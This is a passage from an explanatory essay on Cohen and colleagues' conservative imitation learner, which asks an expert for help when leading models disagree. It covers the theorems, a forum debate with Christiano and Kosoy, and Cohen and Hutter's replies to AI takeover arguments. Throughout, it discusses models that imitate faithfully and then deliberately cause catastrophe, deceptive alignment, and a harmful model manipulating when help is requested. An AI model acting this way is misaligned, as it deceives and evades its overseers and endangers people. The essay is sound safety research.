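2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. A model stays in the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
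3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability q it lets the expert choose.

In this example α is 0.05, so the learner drops model D:

| Model | Posterior weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the true model) | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
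| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest among A, B and C | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The learner goes left with probability 0.5, goes straight with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. At α = 0.01, model D would stay in the leading set, so every minimum would be 0 and the learner would always ask. A smaller α is therefore safer but takes up more of the expert's time.

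With the expert's answers included, the learner goes straight with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the expert's 0.3. As long as the true model is in the leading set, no action can be more than 1 + q times as likely as under the expert, so an action the expert would never take has probability zero.

Step 1 counts only actions that the expert chose, so the learner never treats its own guesses as evidence. Suppose the learner's list for the two-door building has one model that always goes left and one that always goes right. On the first trip, both minimums are 0, so the learner asks the expert, sees which door the expert uses, and uses that door from then on.

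### Five theorems

Let m be the number of available actions and let S = m·(24/w + 12)/α³. Cohen and colleagues prove five results.

1. The learner asks less and less. Summed over all steps, the average of q³ is limited:

   average of Σ q³ ≤ S

2. The true model probably never leaves the leading set:

   P(true model always leads) ≥ 1 − α/w

3. The learner's own choices approach the expert's. Let d be the total difference, across actions, between the probability that the learner takes an action unaided and the expert's probability for it. If the true model always leads, then

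   average of Σ d³ ≤ S / (1 − α/w)

4. Whole histories stay fairly similar. If the true model always leads, then over the first t steps

   KL(learner‖expert) ≤ S^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

5. Unlikely events stay unlikely. If an event has probability p when the expert acts throughout, and z = t²S/(27p), then the probability that it happens within t steps under the learner while the true model leads is at most

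   t²S / ( log z − 3·log log(1 + z^(1/3)) )³

The first result involves q³ because of how the learner gets its data. The proof bounds the sum of q² over the steps when the learner sees the expert act, and each step is one of these with probability q, which adds the third factor. Even if the sum of cubes is finite, the learner can keep asking questions forever, though less and less often. For example, if q were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

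The second result holds because, under Bayesian updating, the inverse of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w.

The fourth result uses the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a learner for taking actions the expert would almost never take. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step goes to zero.

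The last two results also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The world must respond to an action the same way whether the expert or the learner chose it, and the expert's behaviour must not depend on who chose the earlier actions.

### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. Each client wants a particular set of probabilities and quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set.

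The learner used α = 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent an average of 487 times, with a spread of 53, and no client ever quit. Clients want a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the learner queried the agent for roughly 4 per cent of recommendations. After 1,000 steps in one run, the most probable model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but other leading models ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The learner therefore made that recommendation unaided with probability 0.11, the lowest of these values.

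The example shows that the algorithm can be cautious and economical when the list is small and contains the expert. The test is easy, though, because the clients' requests are random and don't depend on earlier recommendations.

### How loose the bounds are

If the 531,441 models have equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10^50 in this example. The first theorem therefore limits the sum of q³ to about 2 × 10^50, which isn't useful here because q can't exceed 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768.

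The bounds aren't informative for much smaller problems either. Take ten equally weighted models, two actions and α = 0.001, so that the true model leads throughout with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Then

S = 2 × (240 + 12) / 0.001³ = 5.04 × 10^11

The first theorem implies that the learner asks at most S^(1/3)·t^(2/3) questions on average in t steps. This bound is below one question per step only when t is larger than S, which takes about 16,000 years at one decision per second. The fifth theorem guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps only if its probability under the expert is below about 10^(−1,600,000).

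To keep α/w fixed, α has to shrink along with w, so S grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Lengthening the list from ten models to twenty multiplies S by about 16. If the true model is a 100-bit program, (1/w)^4 is 2^400, or more than 10^120.

Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest that the learner could begin by asking the expert many times in a row, which may make the true model's weight much larger. If each answer rules out half of the remaining models, 19 answers are enough to single out one model among 531,441. This wouldn't work if most of the models each differed from the expert at just one step.

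The fifth theorem shows that an event's probability under the learner goes to zero as its probability under the expert does, which earlier theory hadn't shown for a learner that can't restart, but it doesn't certify any practical system. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance for making one. They accept that no computational model will match a person exactly, and leave the case of an approximate match to later work.

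### Hypotheses that agree with the expert until it matters

Cohen presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment here means ensuring that the model that training selects doesn't pursue a goal of its own. A model with such a goal could predict the expert perfectly for years, then make one deliberately harmful prediction. Cohen claimed that asking for help whenever plausible models disagree would limit the damage.

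Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied with a hard case, which appears in full in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The learner has N models of a deterministic expert, one correct and N − 1 harmful, and faces N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one unknown decision, all the harmful models output the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, all but one of the harmful models output the right action, and the remaining one marks that action as catastrophic.

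Every decision therefore looks the same to the learner, with N − 1 models on one side and one on the other. Siding with the majority is right every time except once, when it is fatal. The only safe policy is to ask at all N decisions, so the number of questions grows like 1/w. Cohen agreed, but noted that the answers gradually rule out some of the harmful models. He also thought the case unrealistic at the start of learning, when any ordinary observation would eliminate at least half of the wrong models. Later, in his view, the important quantity is the weight of the harmful models relative to that of the correct one.

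Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a scheme that uses this comparison directly. She assumed deterministic models and two actions. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of at least w and all the harmful models together have at most h. At each step, for each action, the learner adds up the prior weights of the models that still fit the data and recommend that action.

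- If one action's total is larger by more than h, or no remaining model recommends the other action, the learner takes it.
- Otherwise, the learner asks.

A lead of more than h means that the same action would win even if the learner could remove every harmful model from the list. While the remaining weight is much larger than h, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half of that weight. After that, each answer removes at least one model. The number of questions is therefore roughly

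log(1/h) + h/w

If h is one in a million and w is one in a billion, the scheme needs about 1,000 questions, whereas Christiano's case would suggest a billion. Christiano accepted that the scheme settles how many questions are needed when the expert is deterministic. If people act partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of h/w.

### How much prior weight harmful hypotheses hold

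The number of questions then depends on h/w, and the participants disagreed about how large that ratio is. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would mean over 10^30 questions. He reasoned that a model of a person might take a trillion bits to write down, so it wouldn't be surprising if the shortest harmful model were 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one. Padding the harmful model with meaningless bits would then produce around 2^100 harmful models shorter than the honest one.

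Cohen expected the difference to go the other way. A harmful model has to predict what the expert would do and also determine when to depart from it. The predicting part is an honest model by itself, and it seems simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Similarly, a harmful model might contain a reasoner with better background assumptions than the learner's programmers wrote down, which would let it infer the expert's behaviour from the data without storing a description of it.

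They also disagreed about when harmful models would err. Cohen suggested that many of them would err at the same few important moments, so a few questions would expose them all. Christiano answered that this makes a moment shared by many models a bad time for any of them to err. He argued that if there are a billion competent harmful models and the learner can ask only a billion questions, it should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would allow.

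These arguments depend on the lengths of certain programs, which nobody in the exchange could measure. Christiano's point about parts and wholes shows that Cohen's argument isn't a proof. It doesn't establish that harmful models are shorter, and his figure of 100 bits is a guess.

Approximating the algorithm with neural networks raises further difficulties. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting weights and checking whether they agree. Evan Hubinger doubted that this would provide enough variety, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave similarly. Checking for agreement would not reveal a flaw that all the networks share.

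*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post from May 2021, makes the same objection to what it calls the "consensus algorithm" and adds others. Running 100 models takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. The list of models would also have to be enormous to contain an exact model of a person. As a crude estimate, just 100 brain cells with ten settings each would give 10^100 candidates.

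The post's decisive objection is that a harmful model can control when the learner asks for help. A single model in the leading set that disagrees with the others is enough to trigger a question, and this could happen when a car is about to crash and there is no time to wait for an answer. One possible reply is that the learner is copying what the person would do if asked at that moment, so its own behaviour adds no new danger. This holds only if asking the person changes nothing else. In a real car, the delay changes what happens next, which violates the fairness condition, so the last two theorems don't apply.

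### The case that imitators would not cause extinction

The theorems concern an algorithm that nobody can run at scale, but *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes an informal argument about any advanced system trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts such a disaster needs to justify every step in their account of how it would happen.

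They answer six arguments, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and his co-authors. They note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and that Branwen considers his scenario worth discussing but not likely.

| Argument | Route to disaster | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | The part of the imitator that decides what to compute seeks control of the world in order to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected the computation, so the simplest account of their effects leaves out the outside world |
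| Cartesian demon | The imitator comes to believe that intelligent beings are sending it its data, and reproduces a harmful "mistake" they insert | An explanation without the beings is simpler |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve X optimally" is a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a human would" | Even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of X |
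| Character destiny | The imitator continues a story in which an AI takes over | The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the real world |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires an ability to plan, which then plans a takeover | Prediction requires human-like planning, and nothing would carry out the resulting plan |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goals imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and acts on its goals later | That part does nothing useful in training, so training would wear it away |

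The reply to the fourth argument seems convincing for an imitator of human authors. The second and sixth arguments are harder to dismiss because they concern models that fit all the training data.

In the second argument, beings in another possible world guess that a predictor might be simulating them. They broadcast accurate data to gain its trust, then send a false prediction when doing so serves their interests. To have any influence, they must pick out worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter point out that the imitator could instead use the simpler explanation that its data come from such a world, without any beings to choose it. Christiano's earlier point about programs applies here too, since a short description of the beings could generate a long description of the worlds they would choose.

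For the sixth argument, Cohen and Hutter imagine a network with one part that computes what a human would do and another that controls whether the result is output. During training, the second part has to let the result through every time. A constant could do the same, freeing the weights for something more useful, so training should gradually replace that part. They also doubt that such a part would form the beliefs it needs, because prediction doesn't require modeling anything that happens after the current computation.

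They acknowledge that the first of these points isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. It is weaker if the two parts share weights, which is quite possible in a transformer. They report no experiment on either point. They also note that the original deceptive alignment paper took its examples from reinforcement learning, so they had to adapt the argument before answering it.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* had already questioned this kind of defence in 2021. If the data describe people who pursue goals, a model needs to represent goals and planning to predict them, so a harmful model may need little extra machinery. Inserting a short piece of code might turn any honest model into a harmful one. The post also argues that refuting particular disaster scenarios is the wrong approach, because safety requires a positive reason to expect that no harmful model will emerge.

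Cohen and Hutter do offer the positive argument that good imitation is safe. But a low loss on human data doesn't guarantee good imitation in rare situations. For example, no human has had the chance to take total control, so the data don't show what people would do with that chance. However, an accidental error in such a situation would probably be clumsy, and taking over the world requires a long series of successful actions that no human has demonstrated. The safety argument is therefore fairly strong for accidental errors, but for a model that errs deliberately, it depends on the same unsettled question of how much prior weight such models have.

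The case is also narrow, because a perfect imitator could still commit fraud or start a fight as often as people do. Its ability may also be limited to roughly what people can already do, which would itself reduce the danger. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents and other systems that plan over the long term far more dangerous than imitators, and they recommend that regulators treat the two kinds differently. Today's leading language models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't cover them directly.

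### Keeping a reward-trained system close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model with rewards while penalizing its KL divergence from the base model, which is an imitator. Cohen et al. (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if the base model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, developers can't rely on this penalty to control an advanced system, even though one might hope that it preserves the imitator's caution.

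An example using the KL divergence shows how this could happen. Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator's estimate is uncertain and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A new policy that always takes the action, and otherwise copies the imitator, has a divergence of log(1,000), or about 6.9, from the imitator. That is within a limit of 0.01 per token, which allows a total of 10 over 1,000 tokens. But the new policy's divergence from the trusted person is infinite. A small amount of uncertainty is harmless while the system only imitates, but training for reward can steer the system toward the very actions the imitator is wrong about.

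Cohen et al. derive their result from algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a pattern is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. However, they consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

One proposal is to replace the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The conservative imitator makes this possible because it gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns it. If one leading model assigns an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and no finite KL limit would allow a policy to take that action unaided. But this again requires the true model to be in the leading set, and nobody yet has a practical way to compute the rule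 for a large system.
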